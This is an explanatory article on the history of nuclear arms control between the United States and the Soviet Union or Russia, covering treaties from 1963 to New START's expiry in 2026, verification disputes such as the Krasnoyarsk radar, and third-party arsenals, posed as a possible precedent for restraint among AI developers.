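# Nuclear arms control between two powers and among several, as a precedent for restraint in AI development

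## What does nuclear arms control limit, and which states has it bound?

In nuclear arms control, rival states agree to limit their nuclear weapons, or the testing and use of those weapons, while remaining rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their arsenals in a series of treaties from 1972 until 5 February 2026, when the last treaty, New START, expired. None of the seven other states with nuclear weapons has ever accepted a treaty limit on how many it has.

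Many writers use the term more widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties for the US Congress, defines it as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, also includes confidence-building measures, expert dialogues and norms of behaviour. Which states have taken part depends on the definition. China has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile tests, which is arms control in Messmer's sense, but it has no agreement with anyone on how many missiles or warheads it may own.

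Nonproliferation aims instead to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its main instrument is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, to which all but four states belong. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom (the P5). It commits them to "pursue negotiations" on ending the arms race (European Council on Foreign Relations, *From declaration to feasibility*), but does not limit how many warheads any of them may build. China is a party, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, judge its arsenal to be the fastest-growing in the world. Disarmament goes further than arms control or nonproliferation and means eliminating a weapon completely.

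### What a treaty can count

A nuclear warhead is the part of the weapon that explodes. The delivery vehicle that carries it to its target can be an intercontinental ballistic missile fired from a silo or a truck, a ballistic missile fired from a submarine, or a bomber. Weapons with intercontinental range are called "strategic". Shorter-range weapons, such as the bombs that the United States keeps at bases in Europe, are called "non-strategic". No treaty has limited non-strategic weapons, except for one class of ground-launched missile.

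A deployed warhead sits on a missile or counts against a bomber ready for use. Others wait in storage, and retired ones wait for dismantlement. The difference is large. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally for the Federation of American Scientists that they have since updated to 2026, credit the United States with about 1,770 deployed warheads, 1,930 in reserve and 1,342 retired. New START's cap of 1,550 applied only to strategic warheads in the deployed group. (The tally runs higher than the cap because it also counts the weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty's rules did not.)

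Negotiators began by limiting what a rival could see. The first agreement on offensive weapons, in 1972, limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes but not bombers or warhead numbers. Warhead caps came into force only with START I, signed in 1991, which required the two sides to destroy surplus delivery vehicles but let them keep the warheads. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1997 that a later treaty should also cover the destruction of warheads, but the negotiations never began.

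States that fear attack care less about the total number of weapons than about how many of their own would survive. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), call the wish to keep this capability perhaps the most important reason why all nine nuclear-armed states continue to modernise their arsenals. Strategic stability is a condition in which no side gains by striking first or has strong reason to enlarge its arsenal. Governments dispute this definition, and much of the dispute is about which weapons undermine stability.

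Missiles with several warheads, each of which can strike a separate target, are the standard example of a weapon that rewards striking first. Suppose that two rivals have 100 silo-based missiles each, with one warhead apiece, and that every warhead destroys the silo it strikes. An attacker must use all 100 of its missiles to destroy the other side's. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker needs only ten missiles to destroy all 100 silos and the 1,000 warheads in them, and it still has 90 missiles. In practice some warheads would miss, and submarines at sea would survive. But both governments know that striking first has this advantage, and Kristensen and Korda describe the result as pressure to launch early in a crisis, before the missiles are lost. START II, which never took effect, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Missile defences raise a related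 worry, since a state might hope to strike first and shoot down the weakened reply. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited such defences.

Parity means rough equality between arsenals, usually in deployed warheads or delivery vehicles. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* treats it as a premise of the two-party model of arms control. The equality could be very rough, as in the 1972 agreement, which allowed the Soviet Union 2,568 missile launchers and the United States 1,764. By 2010 the two countries' limits were identical.

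Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to an agreement. A state can watch silos and submarine bases without entering the other side's territory, using its own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. But satellites cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. START I added on-site inspections and exchanges of data, including telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. New START also had inspections, but the COVID-19 pandemic halted them in 2020 and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 while promising to respect the caps. Kristensen and Korda, who used to draw on the treaty's declarations, now estimate American and Russian deployments without them.

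### The nine arsenals

The figures below are estimates by Kristensen and colleagues for the start of 2026. The stockpile covers warheads available to the armed forces, whether deployed or stored. The last column adds retired but intact warheads.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
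| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | about 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | about 4,012 | about 9,745 | about 12,187 |

Russia and the United States hold 83 per cent of the world's stockpiled warheads. SIPRI publishes the same totals, but Kristensen and Korda work on both sets of estimates, so the match is not independent confirmation. Subtracting India's stored warheads from its stockpile leaves a dozen, and Kristensen and Korda think India may have begun to put a few on a single submarine. They estimate that North Korea has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for at least 90 warheads and has probably assembled about 60. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

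Much of the present argument over arms control depends on the size of China's arsenal, which China has never disclosed. In their study of Chinese forces, Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce an American estimate of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to newly built silos. Without those, the total is roughly 460. They settle on 620 by assuming that China has already produced warheads for missiles it is still fielding. The Pentagon's published estimate, in the "low 600s", describes the stockpile through 2024 and is therefore almost two years old.

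American forecasts of China's arsenal have a poor record. The Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it might have over 460 by 2020. In 2020, the Pentagon estimated that China had a number in the low 200s. Others think the forecasts are now too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". That is not true of the 1984 and 1999 forecasts, though it may be true of more recent ones. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It no longer repeats its earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035, which would still be less than half the present American stockpile.

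Kristensen and colleagues nevertheless trust their estimate for China more than those for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, but less than those for the United States, Russia, Britain and France. These last four are becoming more secretive too. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal.

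### The agreements, 1963 to 2010

The table lists the main agreements by year of signature. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, has compiled the terms of the American–Soviet and American–Russian agreements.

| Year | Agreement | Parties | What it limited | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom; later over 100 others | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | In force |
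| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | All but four states | Spread of nuclear weapons to further states | In force |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | Missile defences: 200, later 100, interceptors a side | Ended by US withdrawal, 2002 |
| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | United States, Soviet Union | Missile launchers: 1,764 American, 2,568 Soviet | Expired 1977 |
| 1979 | SALT II | United States, Soviet Union | 2,250 strategic delivery vehicles a side | Never in force |
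| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | United States, Soviet Union; later its successor states | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended by US withdrawal, 2019 |
| 1991 | START I | United States, Soviet Union; later its successor states | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles a side | Expired 2009 |
| 1993 | START II | United States, Russia | 3,000–3,500 deployed strategic warheads a side | Never in force |
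| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Open to all states | All nuclear explosions | Never in force |
| 2002 | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | United States, Russia | 1,700–2,200 deployed strategic warheads a side | Replaced by New START, 2011 |
| 2010 | New START | United States, Russia | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed delivery vehicles a side | Expired 5 February 2026 |

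Every agreement that set numerical limits on nuclear arsenals was a bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union or, later, Russia. When the Soviet Union broke up, some of its weapons were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and those countries joined START I as they returned the warheads to Russia. They joined as successors to the Soviet Union, so the treaty still covered only two arsenals. The agreements with many members restrict testing or the spread of weapons, but let each nuclear state choose the size of its arsenal. Two of these agreements are still in force, but none of the numerical limits is.

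How much the caps achieved is debatable. The world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986, nearly six times as many as now. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the decline came in the 1990s, though officials often credit recent treaties for it. The Congressional Research Service adds that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned forces much, though the talks kept open one of the few channels between the two governments. Some of the deepest cuts were made without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals of short-range weapons, and the Arms Control Association estimates that the two countries withdrew about 18,000 non-strategic warheads from deployment. The pledges included no inspections, and doubts remain about how fully Russia carried them out.

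No successor to New START is under negotiation. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty lapsed without an American reply, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The Trump administration wants China in any new agreement, but China refuses, saying its forces are "not on the same scale", according to *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, in the Los Angeles Times. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) records. In an editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's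 director, Daryl Kimball, calls the result "woefully insufficient" and recalls that the P5 have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

People concerned with artificial intelligence look to the record of nuclear arms control because rivals in AI may face a similar choice. Each may prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet race anyway because it most fears being the only one to hold back. Messmer writes that American and Soviet leaders came to see unfettered competition as against their own interest, since it threatened economic ruin and made unintended escalation more likely. They found limits that both could accept for a time. There are more than two frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. What made nuclear limits work between two powers, how did additional parties affect bargaining,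 verification and trust, and how much of that experience applies to rivals that include companies as well as states?

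## How did Washington and Moscow agree on limits and keep them?

American and Soviet leaders took more than five years to get from a first proposal to a first limit. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Congress and the public were pressing him to deploy missile defences and to build more weapons that could penetrate Soviet defences. If he gave way, he expected Kosygin to do likewise, and both countries would run up "colossal costs" without making their people much safer. *No Losers*, an essay by Perkovich for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, dates the start of the arms limitation process to this letter. The two governments discussed arms limits at a summit later that year, and in July 1968 Johnson announced that negotiations would begin. A month later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks never took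 place, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). President Nixon's negotiators opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969.

### The freeze of 1972

Johnson's letter already contained the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty. A country that sees its rival building defences will add missiles to overwhelm them, and the rival will then want more missiles. Each government agreed to stay vulnerable, which removed one of the other's reasons to build more missiles. The State Department (1972) made the same argument when it submitted the treaty to Nixon.

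The treaty banned nationwide missile defences. Each side could defend one area around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The negotiators took particular care over radars, because a nationwide defence depends on large ones that take years to build. Each side could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, where they would be little use for defending the interior.

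Nixon's staff described the bargaining in a secret May 1972 briefing, *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, published by the Office of the Historian. They wrote that Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on defences alone, which would have left their own growing missile forces untouched. If offensive weapons had to be included, the Soviets wanted to count American aircraft based abroad and on carriers. In May 1971 the two sides settled on a treaty for defences and a parallel, temporary freeze on some offensive weapons. Because the freeze would be short and partial, Moscow could leave out the aircraft without permanently giving up its demand to count them.

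Submarines caused the next deadlock. Soviet shipyards were building eight or nine missile submarines a year, while the United States had none under construction. Moscow resisted a limit on them and also demanded more missile-defence sites than the Americans would have. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, hinted that the United States could be flexible on missile defences if the Soviet Union accepted a ceiling on submarines. In the spring of 1972 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered a ceiling and dropped the demand for extra sites. The United States had to abandon a second missile-defence complex it had begun building in Montana.

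The resulting limits were unequal.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers, frozen | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers in 1972, including those under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| Heavy bombers, not limited | about 450 | about 190 |

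The launcher figures come from the treaty text and official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021). The bomber figures come from the National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, which American officials drafted to defend the agreements before Congress. Adding the ceilings for land-based and submarine launchers gives the totals usually quoted, 1,764 for the United States and 2,568 for the Soviet Union. Neither country could reach both of its ceilings at once, because each extra submarine launcher had to replace an older launcher. The United States could have 710 submarine launchers only by retiring 54 land-based missiles, so its real maximum was 1,710 launchers.

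American officials accepted fewer launchers because the United States was ahead in weapons the freeze did not count. It was fitting missiles with separately aimed warheads (MIRVs), which would raise the Minuteman land-based force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100. The new Poseidon submarine missile could carry ten warheads. The United States also had more than twice as many heavy bombers as the Soviet Union, and the freeze stopped none of its programmes. The Soviet Union kept its lead in launchers and missile size. It argued that British and French submarines justified its larger submarine fleet, though Washington refused to endorse that reasoning. Each government could therefore count the weapons in a way that showed rough parity.

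The officials who drafted the notes advised their colleagues to compare the freeze with what would happen without it. They estimated that the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines in five years without the freeze, instead of 62. Although they were trying to win support for the freeze, they conceded that Moscow might never have intended to build more land-based missiles.

Senator Henry Jackson charged that the agreement locked the United States into a four-to-one disadvantage in missile payload and left the Soviet Union free to multiply its warheads. Kissinger, in a *Backchannel Message* from Moscow, called the first charge absurd, since the United States had no programme that would have improved its payload within five years. He admitted that warheads were a problem, but thought that only a ban on MIRVs would have solved it and that no such ban was obtainable. The Americans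 had proposed to limit the testing and deployment of MIRVs, which they could check from outside. The Soviet Union, which was behind and still needed to test, wanted to limit production and deployment instead, but refused the inspections needed to check production. The freeze did not limit MIRVs, and the competition moved from launchers to warheads. By 1991 each side had between 10,000 and 12,000 warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

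The freeze prohibited converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two delegations also failed to agree on what a "heavy" missile was. The Americans had proposed a limit of 70 cubic metres, just above the size of the standard Soviet missile. When Moscow would not accept any definition, the Americans issued their own statement, which did not bind the Soviets.

### From a freeze to reductions

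The SALT II negotiations lasted almost seven years, under three American presidents. The United States now wanted equal totals. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The Soviet Union gave up its numerical lead, and the limits again excluded American aircraft in Europe. But the negotiators could not agree on how to treat cruise missiles or whether the new Soviet Backfire counted as a heavy bomber. In March 1977 President Carter proposed much deeper cuts, which Moscow rejected as a departure from Vladivostok. The treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 lowered the total to 2,250 and put several of the hardest questions into a protocol that would last only until the end of 1981, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

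Satellites could not see the warheads inside a missile, so SALT II counted them by missile type. Once either side had tested a type with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as carrying them, regardless of what it actually carried.

The treaty then met opposition in the Senate, where critics worried most about the greater lifting power of Soviet missiles and 19 senators signed a letter of concerns, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on the negotiations. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Both governments nevertheless promised to observe the terms. Ronald Reagan accused Moscow of breaking that promise but kept to the policy until May 1986.

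The INF Treaty began in November 1981, when Reagan proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles, an offer few expected Moscow to accept. Perkovich traces the proposal to Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, and to the administration's need to appear interested in arms control while it asked Congress for new weapons. Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, as American missiles arrived in Europe, and returned in 1985. According to *Milestones*, a State Department history, they then demanded that Reagan give up the Strategic Defense Initiative, his programme for defending the country against missiles, and the talks stalled again. By 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev had dropped this condition. The treaty that he and Reagan signed on 8 December 1987 committed the Soviet Union to destroying 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, by the count in the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range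 Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles, but the treaty also removed American missiles within range of Soviet territory. Because the limit was zero, the two sides did not have to argue over ratios.

START I, signed in 1991, 24 years after Johnson's letter, was the first treaty to reduce strategic warheads. It cut each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 delivery vehicles. The heavy Soviet missiles had worried American negotiators since 1972. Moscow now agreed to eliminate 22 of their launchers a year for seven years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991), which halved the force to 154. The Americans had tried to prohibit mobile land-based missiles in 1972 because they were hard to monitor, but now accepted them under a limit of 1,100 warheads. In practice, only the Soviet Union had such missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's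 *START I at a Glance*.

The next treaty to take effect, SORT, was far simpler. In 2002 Vladimir Putin wanted a binding text, while George W. Bush's administration wanted to keep its freedom of action. The treaty required each side to have between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but Bush kept the right to store surplus warheads instead of destroying them and to arrange the remaining forces as he liked. SORT had no verification rules of its own and relied on those of START I. When START I expired in December 2009, inspections stopped for 14 months, until New START took effect.

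In the New START negotiations, the United States wanted to restore inspections. Russia wanted limits on missile defence but got little more than a sentence in the preamble acknowledging that offensive and defensive weapons are connected. Both countries accepted a cap of 1,550 deployed warheads and had made the required cuts by 2018.

American presidents also had to bargain at home, since a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Perkovich argues that they usually win the support of military leaders and sceptical senators by promising money for weapons that the treaty does not limit. He quotes Senator Stuart Symington, who complained in 1972 that the administration was using SALT to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". The 1972 notes drafted by officials do end with a request for Congress to give "strong support" to a new submarine, a new bomber and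 a missile defence for Washington.

### Why the limits held

Explanations of why the two governments could agree usually start with mutual vulnerability. Neither could hope to disarm the other, so extra weapons added little safety. But this vulnerability was partly a result of arms control as well as a cause of it. Both countries had missile defences under way in 1972, and the ABM Treaty kept them small. American leaders also did not accept vulnerability permanently. Reagan hoped to escape it, and George W. Bush took the United States out of the treaty in 2002.

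Rough parity mattered because it gave each side something to trade. In 1972 the United States could not add submarines before 1978 and the Soviet Union was behind in MIRVs, so each had reason to fear what the other would do in the next five years without an agreement. Perkovich warns that a treaty loses support when the balance shifts, because the side that falls behind becomes interested in cheating or leaving. He suspects that Russia came to see the INF Treaty this way.

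Each government also had one main rival. Kissinger could offer concessions on missile defence in return for a limit on submarines because Moscow both wanted the concessions and could grant the limit. Any weapon that either side gave up reduced the threat that the other was preparing for.

The two governments also expected to meet again. The 1972 freeze lasted only five years and committed them to "active follow-on negotiations", so they didn't have to settle everything at once. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, declared that his country might leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller offensive limits within those five years. The deadline passed in 1977 without a new agreement, and the United States stayed in. Repeated dealings seem to have helped more by giving both sides a reason to postpone hard questions than through threats like this one, though some of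 those questions stayed open for decades.

The ABM Treaty created a permanent body, the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met to discuss compliance and agree on procedures for dismantling weapons. If one side's satellites picked up something suspicious, its representatives could raise the matter there, and the other side could volunteer information to clear it up. The two sides could also discuss interference with satellites or attempts to conceal weapons from them. But the commission had no power to rule on disputes.

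### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Around 1979 the Soviet Union began to build a radar 30 storeys high near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the border, but this one was deep inside the country and faced north-east across Soviet territory. Soviet officials told the Americans it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) uses documents from both governments to show that what each believed privately differed from its public position. In June 1986 a secret CIA report concluded that the radar would fill a gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and that the Soviet Union had put it in the wrong place to save money and to be near transport. That December Vitaly Katayev, an official of the Communist Party's Central Committee, admitted in an internal note that the radar broke the treaty, but his superiors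 went on denying it in public.

In September 1987 the Soviets let a group that included members of the US Congress visit the site and take more than 1,000 photographs. The next month Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year, and Shultz replied that only dismantlement would be enough. In November the ministers responsible for Soviet arms control policy advised holding out for American concessions in return. Their paper, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), also complained about a new American radar in Greenland.

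At a meeting in Geneva in August 1988, the United States declared that new arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar came down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. It also threatened to call the radar a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offered to turn the station into a space research centre. In September 1989, Gorbachev promised to take it down without conditions. Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament in October and said that the leadership had needed time to learn "the whole truth". Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the ministers' paper two years earlier. The Soviets began dismantling the station in May 1990 to try to clear the way for START I, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station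 Being Dismantled* (1990).

Detecting the radar was easy, since nobody can hide a building of that size from satellites. Getting Moscow to correct the violation took years and involved foreign ministers and heads of government, with a treaty that Moscow wanted as the incentive. The Americans gave a more alarming account in public than in private. In its statement at Geneva, published by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), the US delegation stressed that such radars could support a nationwide missile defence. Two years earlier, the CIA had told the US government that the Soviet Union was filling a gap in its warning system and cutting costs.

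### What failed after 2020

New START had a complaints commission too, and most of the other conditions were still present when it began to fail. The United States and Russia remained vulnerable to each other, their limits were identical, and they had been negotiating for half a century. The one condition that had weakened was having a single rival, as American planners had begun to worry about China as well. Yet inspections did not resume after the pandemic, and in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, calls the treaty a "hollow shell" from that point on. Russia promised to respect the caps, so the limits survived for a time without the measures for checking them. The conditions that had helped the two governments reach agreements were evidently not enough to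 keep them inspecting each other during a war.

Cold War critics of arms control used to say that it was possible only when relations were good enough to make it unnecessary. The record gives them some support. The invasion of Czechoslovakia prevented the talks planned for 1968, the invasion of Afghanistan stopped the Senate's debate on SALT II, and Russia stopped participating in New START during the war in Ukraine. Perkovich replies that restraint can improve relations, which then makes further restraint easier. Relations and arms control did improve together in the late 1980s, but it is hard to prove that one caused the other, because Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy on both.

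There is better evidence that arms control can survive bad relations. Nixon signed the 1972 agreements in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Washington and Moscow continued to say they were observing SALT II for six years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though each side's compliance was disputed. Albertson argues that binding treaties are useful to rivals who distrust each other, and in the next treaty he would prioritise inspections and data exchanges over numerical caps. He also quotes Paul Warnke, a former American negotiator, who said in 1986 that one of the real problems of arms control was that "neither side needs a deal".

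## How did the two-party treaties cope with nuclear states outside them?

Other nuclear states complicated the bargain between Washington and Moscow from the beginning. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so the SALT negotiators always had at least three other arsenals to consider. They mostly ignored these arsenals, but the Soviet Union asked for extra weapons to compensate for those of Britain and France, and Washington and Moscow each sounded out the other at some point about joint action against China. In 2002 and 2019 the United States left treaties with Russia partly because of missiles in other countries.

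### The test ban of 1963

By August 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the two larger powers had each set off more than 200 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. France had set off four and China none. The ban was a minor constraint on states that had already learned so much from atmospheric tests and could go on testing underground, but it would have held back a state that was just starting. President Charles de Gaulle refused to join, although President Kennedy hinted at technical help if he did. The Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud". France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

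Kennedy had hoped for more than a treaty without China. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act to stop China from building a bomb or accept American action to stop it. Khrushchev would not say, even though his alliance with China was breaking up that month. China tested its first bomb 15 months later.

The American negotiators also wanted the right to withdraw if another country's tests made the ban dangerous to observe. The Soviet negotiators objected, and the two sides settled on vaguer wording that lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The ABM and INF treaties used the same formula, with six months' notice, and the United States later invoked it to leave both.

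### Sentinel, a defence against China

In a San Francisco speech in September 1967, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against missile defence much as Johnson had in his letter to Kosygin that January. He then announced that the United States would build a light defence against China anyway. The system, called Sentinel, was to cost about $5 billion. China had exploded a hydrogen bomb three months earlier but had no missile that could reach the United States. McNamara expected China to have such missiles in the early 1970s, but it deployed its first around 1981.

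McNamara himself called the grounds for the decision "marginal". An election was coming, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and many members of Congress were pressing President Johnson to build some kind of missile defence. A light system against China was the smallest that might satisfy them. China was therefore at least partly a justification for a system that Johnson had other reasons to build.

Soviet planners had little reason to be reassured by the stated purpose, because interceptors that could hit Chinese warheads could also hit Soviet ones. A defence that could stop 50 warheads, for example, would make little difference against an attack with 1,000. But if the United States struck first and only 100 Soviet warheads survived to retaliate, the same defence would stop half of them. The United States might also expand a light system into a heavy one, and could do so more quickly because the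 radars, which take longest to build, would already be in place. McNamara warned in the same speech that there would be pressure to expand the system.

President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard in 1969 and moved it from the cities to the missile fields, but he still listed a Chinese attack among the dangers it would guard against. By June 1970 Soviet diplomats had suggested something similar, a limited agreement that would restrict missile defences to what each side needed against attacks by third countries. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, a section of its published records on SALT, shows that Nixon underlined Kissinger's report of this and wrote beside it "very significant! China. Phase II". By "Phase II" he apparently meant the next stage of Safeguard.

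The ABM Treaty of 1972 did leave each side with a defence on about that scale, and it affected countries that took no part in negotiating it. The 100 interceptors allowed around Moscow would have made little difference to an American attack with thousands of warheads, but they were a serious obstacle for Britain, which could count on having one submarine at sea with 16 missiles. Britain spent about £1 billion on a programme, Chevaline, to get its warheads past them. Without the treaty, though, the Soviet Union could have built many more interceptors, so Britain and France were better off with the limit, and they gave up no weapons to get it.

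### The Soviet approach of 1970

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. The Nixon administration was meanwhile trying to improve relations with Beijing. Under Johnson, the State Department had routinely given the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, detailed records of American talks with Chinese diplomats in Warsaw, to calm Soviet suspicions. Nixon's White House decided not to continue this when the talks resumed. *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East* includes a December 1969 memorandum by Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council staff that describes the Johnson-era practice.

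The Soviet Union raised the subject in SALT on 30 April 1970. Vladimir Semenov, its chief negotiator, proposed measures against accidental and unauthorised launches, and others to reduce the chance of war through a "provocative attack by a third party", in which another country might fire a missile so that one superpower blamed the other. His only concrete example of a measure was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol, according to a telegram quoted in the notes to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (1970). Washington was cautious even about accidents, and had its delegation revise a draft reply so that it did not imply joint American–Soviet systems for dealing with them.

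In early July, at a concert in Vienna, Semenov handed Smith a note that went much further. According to Kissinger's memoir *White House Years* (1979), it proposed that the two powers act together to prevent a provocative attack if they discovered plans for one, and retaliate together if they were too late. The note did not name China, but American officials evidently had China in mind, since the State Department's *Index* to the SALT records lists three National Security Council memoranda on provocative attacks under China as well.

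A few days later, Kissinger told Dobrynin that the note "seemed almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that committed provocative acts, according to Kissinger's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Dobrynin replied that the delegation in Vienna had written the text and that he had had doubts about it himself, fearing that people would read too much into it. Moscow would drop the clause if the Americans objected, he said, but it still wanted an agreement on provocative attack, which he called the "major political fact" for the Soviet Union. Kissinger did not refuse outright in this conversation. He said Nixon considered the note's political side its most important part and thought such a serious matter should be discussed at a higher level than SALT. Kissinger then returned to his earlier suggestion of talks on fundamental issues, and Dobrynin changed the subject.

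Nixon rejected the alliance. In September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear accidents that required each to notify the other of an unexplained nuclear incident, but did not commit them to act against anyone. By then Kissinger had been to Beijing in secret, and Nixon followed in February 1972. If the United States had joined Moscow against China, it would have lost a new relationship that was useful against Moscow. Leonid Brezhnev tried again with a proposed pact on the use of nuclear weapons. The text that he and Nixon signed in 1973 only required the two countries to consult urgently if either came close to nuclear war, with each other or with another country.

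Both attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union to act together against China failed because the government receiving the offer saw more advantage in declining it. In 1963 Khrushchev was still competing with Beijing for leadership of the communist world and could hardly side openly with Washington against it. By 1970, when Moscow made the offer, the United States had begun to see China as a possible partner.

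### Counting the British and French forces

Britain and France were a different problem for Moscow, because they were American allies with missiles aimed at the Soviet Union. Nine days before the 1972 freeze on missile launchers was signed, the Soviet negotiator Semenov declared that his country would accept a combined total of up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its allies. If the allies built more, the Soviet Union would claim the right to a matching increase.

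The United States had 41 submarines with 656 launchers. Britain had four submarines and France had built or planned five, each with 16 launchers, which added nine submarines and 144 launchers and brought the totals to exactly 50 and 800. The Soviet ceilings were 62 submarines and 950 launchers, so British and French boats accounted for only part of the Soviet advantage. Soviet negotiators also argued that the Soviet Union needed more boats to keep the same number on station, because American submarines had bases in Scotland and Spain, much closer to their patrol areas.

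Smith replied that the United States did not accept the validity of these considerations. Semenov repeated his statement on the day of the signing, and Smith repeated his answer. The treaty text therefore contained no compensation, but the Soviet Union got a higher ceiling and could tell its generals that it had been compensated. Britain and France never exceeded the figure while the freeze lasted, so the Soviet reservation was never tested.

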